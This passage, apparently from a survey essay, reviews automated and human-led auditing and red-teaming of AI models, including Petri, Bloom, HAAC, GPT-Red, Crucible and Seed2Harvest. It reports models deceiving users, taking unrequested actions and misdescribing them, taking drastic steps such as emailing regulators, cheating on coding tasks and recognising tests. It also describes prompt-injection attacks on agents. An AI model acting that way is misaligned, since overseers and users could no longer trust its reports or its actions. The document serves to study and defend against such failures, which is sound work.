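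The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. If the system tells the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, without mentioning the savings. Only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch, so it can compare the two replies to see whether the system's caution depends on obvious warning signs. However, a system that helps plan an ordinary road trip has done nothing wrong, so someone still has to decide whether the softened version is a fair test.

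The judge model picks out passages as evidence and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list. The first version of Petri listed 36 behaviours, including deceiving the user and self-preservation. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, against their instructions, because it contained something else worth flagging. Adding categories such as "disappointing behavior" seemed to help. The judge now also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the auditor ran a valid scenario, and Meridian Labs recommends checking these scores before trusting the others.

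In the first large run, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the seeds used. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 often took unrequested actions and misdescribed them when questioned.

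Anthropic wrote the seeds, and its own models ranked at or near the top both times. This is a reason for caution about the rankings, although the seeds are public and other people can change them. Anthropic said it handed Petri to Meridian Labs for similar reasons, to make the tool independent of any AI company so that people would see its results as neutral.

Petri can also test explanations of model behavior. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, working for a fictional company, reported wrongdoing to outsiders. From these they identified four possible influences, and Petri made it easy to test them by varying each one across several models. Models reported more often when they worked autonomously and less often when the company's leaders appeared uninvolved. Dramatic hints, such as a remark that the regulator must not find out, measurably affected only Sonnet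 3.7 and Opus 4.1. Some models still tried to report a company that was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly responding to how closely the story resembled one about wrongdoing.

### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Petri looks for behaviours that may be concerning, and Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. For Bloom, the researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. One description covers "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's false beliefs, such as the belief that they can communicate telepathically with their pet.

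Bloom then works in four stages. First, a model expands the description into an account of what to measure. It then writes detailed scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Third, a model plays the user and any tools in each scenario. Finally, a judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model, or 19,200 in all. They say designing and generating these tests took only a few days.

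To check Bloom's measurements, researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as excessive flattery, and compared these models with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the uninstructed model promoted itself just as much. The best judge's scores correlated closely with human scores on 40 transcripts (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

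Bloom only partly supports the claim that automated tests can be repeated exactly. It writes new scenarios for each run unless the researcher fixes single-turn prompts in advance. When Gupta and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, the overall rates mostly changed little, but changing the models or settings could change the results a lot. For example, one model had instructions to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. It scored about one point above the normal version when GPT-5 played the user, and about six points above it when other models did.

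The settings also affected rankings. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves when judging, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed with how much the testing model reasoned. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their configuration with every result. They also warn that Bloom is a poor tool for counterfactual pairs, because it can't guarantee that two tests will differ by exactly one word. It is also not well suited to checking whether code works or a proof is right.

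Meridian Labs has since rebuilt the tool on top of Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the new version turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions and scoring categories, which Petri then uses.

### What laboratories do with the results, and what people still do

Laboratories now report automated audits in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

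Automated audits are only part of the evidence. One of Anthropic's system cards lists the audit alongside reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use and a review of the model's training data. These sources can conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 more likely than recent models to say it was being tested, while the Petri data suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong, so people still had to decide which measurement to believe.

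People also decide what to look for. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one that a person had written. It wanted a person to set the goals, choose and improve the seeds, and correct the model's variations. Bloom, released ten weeks later, generates its own scenarios, so Anthropic's assessment may already be out of date for behaviours that someone has named. Naming those behaviours still takes work. When the Petri team writes new seeds, it spends most of its time brainstorming behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues.

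Researchers using Bloom are most involved just after the first scenarios appear, when they check whether the scenarios capture the intended behaviour. People also read the most striking transcripts and compare some of the judge's scores with their own. Of the seven steps in the testing loop, these tools automate writing, running, judging and much of the sorting. People still do most of the work of choosing what to test and deciding what to do about a failure.

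### When the system recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and the audit will then overstate its safety. Scenarios written by a model often contain signs that they are tests. In early Petri transcripts, some messages carried dates from 2024, before the tested model had finished training. The auditor's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

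Researchers measure whether a model recognizes a test in two ways. The first is how often the model says, in its reasoning or its answer, that it suspects a test. This gives a lower bound, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time. The second is the *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge model, shown an audit transcript beside one from real use, picks the audit as more realistic. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

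Anthropic first tried to remove the signs that a scenario was a test. In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The team also added more concrete detail to the seeds. Together, the two changes cut the rate of voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios hid the temptations so well that some models never noticed them.

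Other researchers replaced invented material with real material. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues built DISH, which places the system under test inside a real coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They also developed critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each action, and a copy of the system under test criticises them and picks the most realistic one. Critique refinement depends on honest feedback from the system being tested.

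*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Lim and Neo cut each session at a natural point and let the auditor continue it. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails, but a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file.

| Change to the audit | System under test | Win rate before | Win rate after |
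|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code (Kissane and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Critique refinement (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Critique refinement | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Critique refinement | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Critique refinement | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| DISH, coding scenarios only | Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| DISH, coding scenarios only | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
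| Continuing a real session (Lim and Neo) | Three models together | 29% | 42% |

The three studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so the rows show progress within each study but not which method is best. The result for continued sessions looks close to ideal, because the original sessions scored only 43%. The models voiced possible suspicion in 5 of 900 audits and never stated outright that they were in a test. However, the comparison with real sessions covered only 90 audits, which continued ten sessions. The transcripts given to the judge also began with the real first part of each session and added at most three new exchanges, so its verdicts were partly based on real text.

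Some scenarios look artificial however well the auditor builds them. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a model learns it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero, rewriting the seed raised it to 15%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real users' harmful requests for tests, so a low win rate may partly reflect how unusual the situation is.

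Making audits more realistic can also leave less computation for finding failures. Critique refinement uses a lot of computation, so Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using a similar amount on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30. The worst branch of each long audit showed more troubling behaviour than critique refinement did, but it was less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as many failures as possible in current models, which rarely seem to behave differently because they are being tested. For anyone worried that a model does behave differently, they recommend more realistic audits.

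It isn't clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. With critique refinement, troubling behaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and decreased in GPT-5.5. But the realistic audits also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harm but went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in extreme situations that the realistic audits no longer created. An artificial scenario can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, even if the model does not recognise the test.

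In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's outputs express suspicion of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The model's internal activity also appears to largely distinguish tests from real use. If a later model's outputs express less suspicion, the scenarios may have become more convincing, or the model may still distinguish tests from real use but no longer mention it.

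## The case for dividing the work step by step

People and models share the work in both AdaTest and Petri, although the two look like opposite choices. Supporters of a third position therefore think the decision to automate should be made separately for each task in an audit, rather than once for the whole audit, because a model may do one task well and another badly.

Mistakes also do more harm at some steps than at others. If a test generator suggests a useless question, the tester wastes one message. If a judge wrongly passes a harmful answer, the failure may reach customers, and nobody has a reason to look at that answer again. The strain on people differs too. Park and colleagues point out that both reading and inventing harmful content can burden testers psychologically. A model that drafts the harmful requests spares testers from inventing them, although they still have to read the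 replies.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had to decide how much to automate in aircraft and control rooms long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each.

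In the testing loop, writing and running test cases gathers information. Forming hypotheses and organising failures are analysis. Choosing what to test and what to do about a failure are decisions, and repairing the system is action. Judging an output involves both analysis and decision, because someone has to notice that a sentence might be harmful and then decide whether it counts as a failure.

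Parasuraman and colleagues took their levels of automation from a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. The scale mainly describes decisions and actions.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
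| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

AdaTest works at about level 3, because it shows the user a short list of likely failures. Petri's auditor model works at about level 8 when it chooses its next message, because a researcher can read the transcript afterwards but doesn't have to.

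A higher level of automation isn't necessarily better. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They recommend that designers first consider the effects on the person, such as workload, awareness of what is happening, complacency and loss of skill, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. By these standards, running tests is easy to automate because software does it reliably, while deciding what counts as harm is much harder.

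Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe the framework as a model of "questionable predictive value" and question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. If they are right, the scale is still a convenient way to describe a testing tool, but a designer who knows that a tool works at level 4 has to watch people use it to find out how carefully they check its suggestions.

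### How HAAC divides an audit

Park and colleagues published the most detailed division of this kind in September 2026 and called it Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC). Each agent is a language model instructed to do one job. In an *automated* activity, an agent works without anyone reviewing each output. In an *augmented* activity, an agent proposes, drafts or flags something and a person decides. In a *reserved* activity, a person works without an agent's help.

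The list of activities comes mostly from earlier research on audits by ordinary users, especially the WeAudit tool. Park and colleagues revised the assignments in 15 sessions over four months with three practitioners who had audited AI systems in e-commerce. They built the workflow into a prototype for testing a shopping assistant. In the table, the auditor attacks the assistant, and the practitioners are the staff responsible for it.

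| Stage | Activity | Mode | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Explore | Augmented | Scenario Generator proposes messages to send | Auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Investigate | Inspect | Reserved | Nothing | Auditor reads the reply and decides how to continue |
| Deliberate | Reflect | Augmented | Detector flags possible failures | Auditor confirms or dismisses them |
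| Deliberate | Report | Augmented | Report Generator writes a draft | Auditor revises and submits it |
| Interpret | Synthesize | Automated | Synthesizer groups the finished reports | Nothing |
| Interpret | Review | Reserved | Nothing | Practitioners decide which failures matter |

The system helps auditors explore because red-teamers tend to improvise. They rely on intuition, which can narrow the attacks they consider, and beginners may know few tactics. The Scenario Generator proposes three messages at a time, each with its tactic and a short reason. One tactic is to ask a question that assumes a false claim about a product. Another is to send a counterfactual pair, such as the same request from a man and from a woman. The auditor chooses what to send because Park and colleagues want a person to control what the audit tests.

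Park and colleagues reserved inspection for the auditor so that the auditor would also control how the conversation develops. In the first version of the prototype, most attacks consisted of a single message. After discussing that version with practitioners, they added longer conversations and had the Scenario Generator suggest follow-up messages that build on the assistant's last reply. This helps with attacks that gradually wear down a limit, such as a shopper's stated budget. But suggesting a next message also encourages the auditor to continue, so an agent now influences a step reserved for the auditor in the table.

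The case for a Detector is that auditors can easily miss one harmful sentence in an otherwise sensible reply. For example, the assistant might recommend a herbal supplement to older adults and add that it helps manage blood sugar and blood pressure. The Detector flags this as an unverified medical claim, identifies the turn where it occurred and rates the risk. Park and colleagues consider models unreliable at deciding whether such a sentence is a real problem in context, so they give the agent what the older theory calls analysis and leave the decision to the auditor.

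Auditors find reports tedious to write and may leave out valid findings, and their reports vary in structure and detail. An agent called the Report Generator therefore writes a first draft, which describes the message, the reply, the type and severity of the failure, and what the assistant should have done.

Grouping the finished reports is the only automated activity. A single audit rarely reveals a pattern, so practitioners need an overview of many. They can open any group in HAAC's dashboard and read its conversations, which offers some protection against wrong groupings. The dashboard also includes failed attacks, so practitioners can compare the number of failures with the number of attempts, and it shows both verdicts when the auditor and the Detector disagreed.

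The label "augmented" covers different amounts of help. On the ten-point scale, the Scenario Generator is at level 3 because it offers a few options, and the Detector is at level 4 because it offers one assessment. The Report Generator is close to level 5 because its draft becomes the final report as soon as the auditor submits it.

Park and colleagues present the table as a design rationale and accept that other allocations are possible. They compared auditing with the full set of agents to auditing with none, but never tested a different allocation. Three practitioners from one industry also did much to shape the table. The reasons for each assignment are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that this arrangement works better than others, such as one in which the auditor judges the conversation without a Detector.

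### What practitioners wanted from the results

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners for about an hour each. All four worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, and their work included maintaining red-teaming procedures and checking failures against company policy. They attacked the shopping assistant once or twice, read records of earlier audits and listed the questions they would want answered. They saw the dashboard only after that, so it couldn't influence their questions.

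All four practitioners first looked at how often attacks succeeded, where and how badly. One then turned to privacy, fairness and policy failures, which her team would escalate however rare they were. Another opened the largest group of failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a moderation filter. A third put severity before frequency. These differences support the decision to reserve the review for people, because the right response to the same records depended on the practitioner's job. A company could write its priorities into an agent's instructions, but a person would still have to set them.

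The practitioners also wanted to know what the audit had covered. The fourth asked who had taken part and what the broad label "safety" included. These details matter because a group may have few failures either because the assistant does well there or because auditors hardly tested it.

Practitioners also wanted to reproduce findings. One wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. Another described a regular cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. Park and colleagues conclude that each record should include the goal of the attack, the full sequence of messages and the grounds for the verdict. It should also show which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the assistant and the agents were used. Anyone could then rerun the tests from an exploratory audit.

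The practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing agents as well. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. They asked when the Scenario Generator's tactics were last updated and whether those tactics reflected current attacks. One worried that generated messages "converge upon averages" and so explore a narrow range of behaviour. Some also feared that a company that introduces such agents may later replace its human auditors with them.

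This checking matters because all four of HAAC's agents and the shopping assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They may share the same gaps, so the Detector may miss a false claim that the assistant makes about a supplement. A change to an agent can also be mistaken for a change in the product. If fewer failures are reported after an update, the assistant may have improved, or a new version of the Detector may be flagging fewer of them. Park and colleagues recommend recording the agents' versions and evaluating the agents periodically, a seventh activity that the table doesn't assign to anyone.

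### OpenAI and CSET on combining people and automation

OpenAI described a looser division of work in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (November 2024). The company used manual, automated and mixed red-teaming. People contributed a variety of problems and an understanding of cultural context, while automated methods produced attacks in large numbers.

According to a white paper from the same day, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own staff usually set the first priorities, because they saw early test results and knew what the model could probably do. Outside experts then refined or broadened those priorities. In the mixed approach, people wrote a first set of prompts and a model produced many more like them. After a round of testing, OpenAI had to determine whether each example broke an existing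 policy or showed the need for a new one. It could then turn the examples into automated tests for later models.

In OpenAI's division, testing for a risk can move from people to software as knowledge about the risk grows, whereas HAAC's table assigns each activity once. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers most useful where reliable benchmarks don't exist yet. For instance, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Once developers know about such a failure, software can check for it in every new version.

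A participant in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming in organisations, described a similar sequence. The participant wanted experts from many fields to supply the first examples and principles, because an automated tool has nothing to build on in a new field.

At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, participants in a red-teaming event looked for flaws in a single language model. Because the model's answers varied, they had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad output. Software such as Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI institute, could take over the tedious work of repeating prompts. But CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that such software could not help users decide what kinds of flaw to look for, which is one of the most important decisions.

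Newer tools have weakened part of that argument. Beutel and colleagues' system lists its own attack goals, and Bloom turns a description of a behaviour into scenarios. Models can therefore suggest what to look for, but their suggestions don't settle which flaws matter for a particular product. The event also showed that a written standard doesn't remove the need for judgement. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model should behave, but a team of judges still spent the whole weekend assessing every report by hand.

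People may become less able to provide that judgement. OpenAI warned that as models grow more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge the risks in their outputs. A company that reserves judging for "a person" may then need a specialist, who will have time to judge far fewer outputs.

### Whether the person really decides

The main objection to dividing the work this way is that people can be assigned a decision without exercising any judgement over it. Park and colleagues tried HAAC with 71 auditors, who had the final say over the reports. The auditors submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without editing them. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but one auditor admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

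Park and colleagues attribute this to the form of the help. A list of possible messages helps auditors think, since they still have to choose one and see what happens. With a finished verdict or report, the reasoning is already done and the auditor only has to accept it. This explanation is consistent with the label "augmented" covering different levels of automation, although the suggested messages also led some auditors to imitate their style.

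Steps reserved for people are open to the same objection when they depend on automated ones. Practitioners who review the dashboard start from the Synthesizer's groups. They can open the underlying conversations, but the more reports there are, the fewer they will open. If they rely on the groups without checking them, the Synthesizer in effect determines which patterns the company notices.

Removing people from these steps would not solve the problem, because the organisation would then have no independent judgement. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare the push to automate red-teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation, and want automation to protect human expertise and well-being as well as improve the results. Expertise matters here because an auditor who only approves drafts gets little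 practice at finding failures and may become worse at spotting a bad draft.

Designers can instead change what the agent gives the auditor. Park and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that decision aids offer evidence and hypotheses rather than recommendations. A Detector built on this idea could point to the sentence about blood sugar, give reasons for and against calling it a failure, and leave the verdict blank. The auditor would then have to form a judgement to finish the report. This would be slower than accepting a flag, which would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

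## Whether automated testers find the failures that people find

Dividing the search for failures between people and models is useful only if each finds failures that the other misses. If an automated tester found everything that people find, a company could automate the search and keep people for the decisions. Most published comparisons measure who finds more failures, but the tester that finds more can still miss most of the kinds of failure that the other found.

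### More failures or more kinds

Suppose two testers each make 100 attempts to get a shopping assistant to misbehave. Tester A has an attack success rate of 80%, but the assistant's failures are all invented discounts or false delivery dates. Tester B has a success rate of only 12%, but those 12 failures are of eight kinds, including false delivery dates, bad medical advice and a leaked home address. Only false delivery dates appear in both sets, so together the testers find nine kinds of failure. A company that employs only A learns about two of the nine, while one that employs only B learns about all of them except the invented discounts.

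The success rate doesn't show whether automated testers find the failures that people find, because it counts the eightieth invented discount the same as the first leaked address. A generator rewarded only for success can even favour repetition, as Beutel and colleagues' did. Counting kinds of failure requires someone to decide which failures belong to the same kind. If false delivery dates for shoes and for medicines have the same cause, a developer would count them once. A safety team might count them separately, because a late medicine can do far more harm.

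### GPT-Red and the people it was compared with

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models with prompt injections. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model disobey the instructions it should follow. An indirect injection is placed in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page. This is especially dangerous for agents, which are models that can act through tools. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

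*GPT-Red*, the accompanying technical paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes self-play training, in which an attacker model, GPT-Red, and the "defender" models it attacks improve by competing. Each round begins with a defender carrying out an ordinary task, such as a web search. The set-up specifies one place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, and a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. GPT-Red therefore has to keep finding new attacks as the defenders learn to resist the old ones.

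In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, which encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. In one early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. The variety came from the defenders, whereas OpenAI's 2024 system had needed a separate reward to produce varied attacks. The evidence that the finished model's attacks are varied comes mostly from the researchers' own reading of them.

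The people in the comparison took part in a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The participants' experience varied widely, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Each of the 41 scenarios specified the agent's task, where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action the attacker had to bring about. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack.

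In the competition, two models differed much more in how often attacks succeeded than in how many scenarios people could break. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. But people broke Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus in 13, which is less than a threefold difference. One participant also wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These count as 21 kinds of failure if failures are grouped by scenario, but only one if they are grouped by technique.

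OpenAI most likely got its figure of 13% for people by rerunning stored attacks, many of them written for other models, and measuring the share that worked on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate and say that the human attacks came from the competition's dataset. The figure can't be the success rate of people's attempts in the competition, because no model's rate was above 8.5%. It also doesn't seem to be the share of scenarios that people broke. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and drew the fewest attempts, but Gray Swan's collection of successful attacks still includes 109 against it, with at most nine from any one scenario. People must therefore have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. OpenAI's copy of the competition may also have left out some scenarios.

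GPT-Red and the human participants didn't have equal resources either. GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target and choose what to submit. People could test drafts during the competition too, but their stored attacks could not adapt any further. When an ordinary GPT-5.5 had to produce a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the people, and it did much better once it could query the target. So part of the gap between 13% and 84% probably comes from the chance to try again. Training also mattered, because GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same access. On ten other tasks, where the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to make progress. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production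 models, which no participant could have matched.

The comparison also reveals little about which kinds of failure each side can find, because the organisers had written every scenario and both sides were looking for ways to cause failures that had already been named. Researchers also gave GPT-Red its goals when it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, but it didn't have to work out what could go wrong with a vending machine. Wallace and colleagues say that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and attempts to obtain forbidden content. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming, but it doesn't name any type of attack that it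 leaves to people.

People and GPT-Red seem to find some of the same things. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Participants in the competition also used a strategy with the same name, and it had the highest success rate of the strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the stored human attacks. This suggests that the automated attacks covered much of what people had found in that competition.

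However, stored attacks are an easier test than people who can adapt to the new model, and developers still pay people to look for attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan reran the competition several times up to August 2026, and that the AI company Reflection and other developers are co-sponsoring a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding prompt injections that work on real products.

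### Crucible: scripts and people on the same challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. They could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, so "automated" here usually means a user's own script. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

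These figures count eventual success, after any number of attempts. A single attempt succeeded only 1.97% of the time, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. The number of attempts alone could produce a large difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

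With *p* at 2%, this gives 15% for 8 attempts and more than 99.9% for 472. Real attempts are not independent, since a script may try one bad idea hundreds of times. But a script can still have a higher solve rate than a person even if none of its messages is better.

The two groups are also hard to separate. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who had used a script. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels. The number of messages was the classifier's strongest signal, so a script that succeeded on its fifth message could have counted as manual work. If a user worked on a challenge both by hand and with a script, the whole effort counted as automated, even if the user had found the winning idea by hand. These mixed efforts made up 187 of the 347 cases in the automated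 group and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

Users also chose their own methods. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, and more reason when they are struggling with one. Automation would then be used more on hard challenges, which would lower its success rate. But users who can write a script may know more about attacking models, which would raise it. Comparing the groups within each challenge accounts for differences in difficulty but not in skill. Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although very few people had used it on some of them.

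The results for individual challenges also give a rough idea of which goals each approach can reach. Users working only by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and users with some automation solved 29. Two were solved only with automation, one only by hand, and the other 27 both ways, so automation mostly reached the same goals more reliably. However, each challenge counts as a single goal, so the results don't distinguish between two quite different weaknesses in the same model.

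Manual solutions were faster than automated ones, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. Mulla and colleagues say that people were 5.2 times faster, but these medians imply nearly eight times. They suggest that intuition lets people jump to a promising idea, as when one user succeeded with the twelfth message. In another example, a script needed 614 messages. But much of the difference probably comes from easy challenges, which people solved before a script was worth writing. The difference also varied by challenge. On one, the median was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 with automation, but automation was typically faster on challenges that connected the model to other software.

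### Seed2Harvest: expanding what people wrote

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and let software try the variations. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of labour on image generators in *From Seed to Harvest*. Their method, Seed2Harvest, started with 1,000 "seed" prompts from an earlier public contest in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced harmful pictures. Quaye and colleagues identified seven strategies in the contestants' notes. Four language models then wrote variations of each seed using each strategy, and software selected the four least similar results for each combination.

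This produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing, whereas the contest had taken months. Five image generators made a picture from each prompt, and three automatic classifiers checked the pictures. Quaye and colleagues also had the models write prompts from the seeds alone and from the strategies alone.

| Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Places named | Entropy of places | Flagged by nudity detector | Flagged by Stable Diffusion filter | Flagged by general classifier |
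|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 58 | 5.28 | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Models with seeds only | From 1,000 seeds | 186 | 6.34 | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Models with strategies only | 1,050 | 130 | 5.99 | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Models with both | 27,650 | 535 | 7.48 | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

Entropy measures how many places appear in the prompts and how evenly the mentions are spread among them. If place *i* accounts for a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the mentions, the entropy is the sum of −*p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> over all places. The human prompts have the same entropy as a set that mentions about 39 places equally often, while the full Seed2Harvest set has the same entropy as one that mentions about 179.

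Some of this gain comes from having nearly 28 times as many prompts, since more prompts can name more places. The models with strategies only are a fairer comparison because they wrote about as many prompts as people did, and they named more than twice as many places. But one of the strategies was to change the place in a prompt, so the models were partly following instructions.

Testing more places may also turn up the same kind of failure again. If a generator shows villages in 50 countries as poor, it may be repeating one stereotype 50 times, whereas a different stereotype for each country would be a new finding. Telling these cases apart may require knowledge of the countries. Quaye and colleagues warn that the models may rely on stereotypes, and that new prompts can repeat the gaps in the seeds.

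The success rates fell on two classifiers and rose on the third. Quaye and colleagues call the rates comparable, but the two sets of pictures differ. For the human prompts, the classifiers checked pictures that contestants had submitted, while for the new prompts they checked every picture the generators made. The classifiers flagged only 15% to 41% of the contestants' pictures, so they may miss many kinds of harm. The rise may also include false alarms. The Stable Diffusion filter checks for 17 sexual concepts, but it flagged pictures from the seeds about bias slightly more often than pictures from the sexual seeds.

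### BenchGuard: what experts and models each missed

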